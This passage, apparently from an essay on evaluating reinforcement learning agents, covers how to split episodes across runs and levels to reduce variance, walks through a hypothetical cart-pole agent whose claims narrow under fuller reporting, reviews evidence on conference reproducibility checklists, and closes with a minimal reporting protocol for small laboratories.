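variance of the mean = σ²_run/R + σ²_level/L + σ²_interaction/(RL) + σ²_episode/(RLE).

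Suppose the score is a success rate and the standard deviations are 0.15 between runs, 0.25 between levels, 0.10 for the interaction and 0.40 between episodes. The table compares three ways to use 500 episodes. The middle columns show how much each source adds to the variance.

| Design | Runs | Levels | Interaction | Episodes | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 runs, 1 level, 100 episodes | 0.0045 | 0.0625 | 0.0020 | 0.0003 | 0.26 |
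| 5 runs, 100 levels, 1 episode | 0.0045 | 0.0006 | 0.00002 | 0.0003 | 0.07 |
| 10 runs, 50 levels, 1 episode | 0.0023 | 0.0013 | 0.00002 | 0.0003 | 0.06 |

Spreading the episodes over 100 levels reduces the standard error from 0.26 to 0.07, with no extra training or episodes. Differences between runs make up 82% of the remaining variance, so adding more levels would hardly help. The third design is slightly more precise but needs twice as much training.

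The first design is also misleading because its data contain no information about differences between levels. The standard error calculated from its five runs would be about 0.08, which is correct for the one level tested but less than a third of the true uncertainty about the family.

The second design estimates individual levels less precisely. Each level gets only five episodes, one from each policy, so the standard error for a single level is about 0.20, compared with 0.08 in the first design. The researcher can estimate the average over the family but can't tell which levels the agent fails on. Ranking the levels to calculate CVaR would mostly select levels where the episodes happened to go badly. With one episode per policy and level, the researcher also can't separate the interaction between policy and level from episode noise.

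A compromise is to draw 20 levels at each of five difficulties and run each policy for one episode on each level. With the same standard deviations, the standard error at each difficulty is about 0.10. The actual error should be somewhat lower, because levels of similar difficulty vary less than levels across the whole family.

Testing two methods on the same levels removes most of the level variance from the difference between their scores. Patterson and colleagues recommend pairing training runs for the same reason, with separate random seeds for the agent and the environment.

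### One agent, reported twice

A hypothetical paper introduces a cart-pole agent that has a memory and trains with random delays. According to the abstract, the agent outperforms PPO, trains reliably and is robust, thanks to its memory. The usual results table would look like this, with three training runs per method and no delay in the tests.

| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| New agent | 0.99 |
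| PPO, default settings | 0.90 |

The fuller report uses ten training runs, and the researchers try 20 settings for each learned method.

| Test | New agent | PPO, tuned | Difference (95% interval) | Hand-designed controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.01 (−0.08 to 0.10) | 0.96 |
| Short delay | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.14 (0.04 to 0.24) | 0.80 |
| Long delay | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.35 (0.22 to 0.48) | 0.40 |
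| Long delay, worst 25% of levels | 0.49 | 0.16 | 0.33 (0.19 to 0.47) | 0.31 |
| Held-out test with sensor noise | 0.51 | 0.53 | −0.02 (−0.13 to 0.09) | 0.70 |
| Lowest-scoring run, no delay | 0.59 | 0.91 | | No training |

The researchers add that nine of the new agent's ten runs scored about 0.99 when there was no delay. In the tenth, the cart often drifted off the right-hand end of the track. Removing the memory lowers success under long delay from 0.60 to 0.57, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

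The results no longer support the claim that the agent outperforms PPO in the standard cart-pole. Part of the original lead came from comparing a tuned method with an untuned one, and the rest came from a set of runs that happened not to include a failure. If one run in ten fails, there is a 73% chance that three runs will include no failures.

The researchers also cannot say that training is reliable. With one failure in ten runs, the true failure rate could be anywhere from less than 1% to about 45%.

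The results support a narrower claim of robustness. The new agent tolerates long delays much better than PPO and better than the hand-designed controller, but under sensor noise it is no better than PPO, and the controller beats both. There is little evidence that the agent's memory is responsible for the improvement under delays. Training with random delays may explain it, but the researchers would need another ablation to find out.

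### What checklists require

Several conferences already make researchers fill in a reporting checklist. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, introduced one for all submissions in 2019, along with a code-sharing policy and a public challenge to reproduce accepted papers. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) describes the programme. Among other things, authors had to state whether they had described how they ran their experiments, defined their error bars, and reported variation as well as averages.

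*FormCoach* (2025), a paper about exercise coaching, reprints more recent instructions from NeurIPS. The conference rejects papers that lack a checklist without reviewing them, and authors have to justify each answer in a sentence or two. Answering "no" is generally not grounds for rejection.

The main conferences on natural language processing (NLP) introduced a similar checklist in 2020. It includes the number of training runs, the range of each hyperparameter, the number of settings tried and the code. None of its 19 items covers how a system performs under changed conditions, so a researcher could answer "yes" to every question after testing only the nominal case.

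The guide by Patterson and colleagues is advice rather than a conference rule, and it is more specific to reinforcement learning. It covers runs, tuning, baselines and the choice of environments in detail. But it is mainly about how well algorithms learn, and less about how a frozen policy performs in conditions it wasn't trained on.

### Whether checklists changed practice

The share of accepted NeurIPS papers that came with code rose from under 50% in 2018 to 74.4% in 2019, when the conference expected code but didn't require it. Some of this increase might have happened without that policy. ICML, another large conference, reached 67% in 2019 by encouraging authors to share their code.

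The effects of the checklist were less obvious. Researchers marked error bars as not applicable for 36% of submissions, although only 9% of submissions were mainly theoretical. About a third of reviewers found the checklist answers useful. Pineau and colleagues found no conclusive evidence that the checklist affected the quality of papers.

The largest analysis, *Reproducibility in NLP* (Magnusson, Smith and Dodge, 2023), studied 10,405 checklist responses from four conferences and found somewhat better results. Submissions reported hyperparameters and summary statistics, such as means and error bars, more often than papers from before the checklist did. Progress may have stalled after this initial rise.

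The comparison probably overstates the improvement, because researchers checked the earlier papers by hand, whereas the later figures are the authors' own answers, which can be wrong. In 2019, authors said they had provided code for 38.8% of NeurIPS submissions, but reviewers confirmed it for only 27.7%. Magnusson and colleagues also found that submissions with "yes" for every item were accepted less often than the general trend predicted, and they suspect that some of those authors didn't answer accurately.

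*Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) makes the more basic objection that a checklist verifies what authors intended, not what they did. Someone who invented their results could fill it in as easily as anyone else.

Publishing code and raw data is a better safeguard, because other people can check them. Pineau and colleagues cite an attempt to replicate results from 255 papers, which succeeded for 63.5% of them. The rate was 85% when the original authors helped and 4% when they didn't reply. Authors with sound results may have been more willing to help, so the help itself may not explain the whole difference.

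All this evidence concerns machine learning in general. There seems to be no comparable study of whether checklists changed how reinforcement learning researchers test robustness. In a hand-picked sample of ten works, some of them outside reinforcement learning, Moumni and colleagues found that five reported seeds or uncertainty. The sample is too small to show how common the practice is.

### Cost, choice of tests and incentives

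The items that require the most compute are ablations and the many extra training runs that Jordan and colleagues consider necessary for reliable intervals. Tomilin and colleagues point out that each additional run takes as much compute as the first, although runs beyond the fifth usually add little precision.

Patterson and colleagues consider five runs too few for strong claims in almost all cases. In one of their examples, about 5% of DQN's runs failed, so even ten runs had a 60% chance of including no failures.

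They advise researchers with little computing power to ask a question they have enough of it to answer, perhaps in a smaller environment, rather than run an incomplete experiment in a large one. They also suggest averaging over a group of related environments, which needs fewer runs in each. Graded tests need no extra training, but they can still require a lot of resources on physical robots or with large language models.

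The choice of disturbances, like the choice of a nominal case, is partly arbitrary, and a laboratory could choose the ones its own method handles best. Researchers can limit this bias by taking the disturbances from measurements or an existing benchmark, and by recording the list and their predictions before the test. Readers can reweight the published levels, but they can't add a disturbance that the researchers left out, so the report needs to state the intended conditions of use.

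A single high number is also easier to advertise than a table that shows the agent's weaknesses. Limited evidence suggests that fuller reporting doesn't hurt a paper's chances. The NLP conferences accepted submissions with more "yes" answers more often, and at NeurIPS, answering "no" to a question was never associated with a higher acceptance rate. But these are correlations, and careful researchers may both report more and do better work. Stating the number of settings tried is also less risky than publishing a test that the agent failed.

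Conferences could change the incentive by adding one question to their checklists: "In which conditions, other than those used for training and tuning, did you test the agent?" Answering "none" wouldn't have to count against a paper, but readers would know how far to trust a claim of robustness.

The nominal average is the right measure for some purposes. If a program will only ever play one fixed game against ordinary opponents, its test conditions are the same as those it will face in use. The average is also appropriate when the agent makes many small decisions, the test conditions match those in use, and only the total result matters. Patterson and colleagues distinguish scientific studies from demonstrations, which show that something is possible. A single successful agent can be enough for a demonstration, as long as nobody presents it as evidence that the method usually works.

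### A minimum version for small laboratories

A laboratory with one graphics processor can leave out several of the eleven items and still give readers much more than a single average:

1. State in one sentence where the agent should work.
2. Train the new method and the main baseline at least five times each, and show every run's score.
3. Choose the disturbance that matters most in use. Test each frozen policy without it, at moderate strength and at full strength, with 20 episodes each and a new random level for each episode.
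4. Run 20 more episodes under a held-out disturbance.
5. Test a random policy and a simple hand-designed rule on the same levels.
6. Try the same number of settings for the new method and the main baseline, and report that number.
7. Publish the code and a spreadsheet with one row per episode.

The tests take 400 episodes per learned method, or 400,000 simulated steps at 1,000 steps per episode. That is less than half the length of one SAC training run in Tanaka and Mahmood's experiments. Agarwal and colleagues' free software, *rliable*, calculates the intervals and draws the performance profiles.

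The laboratory then has to limit its claims to what its experiments support. Without ablations, it can't say which component made the agent robust, and five runs are too few to show that training is reliable. With one episode per policy on each level, it can report an average for each difficulty but should not name the worst levels.
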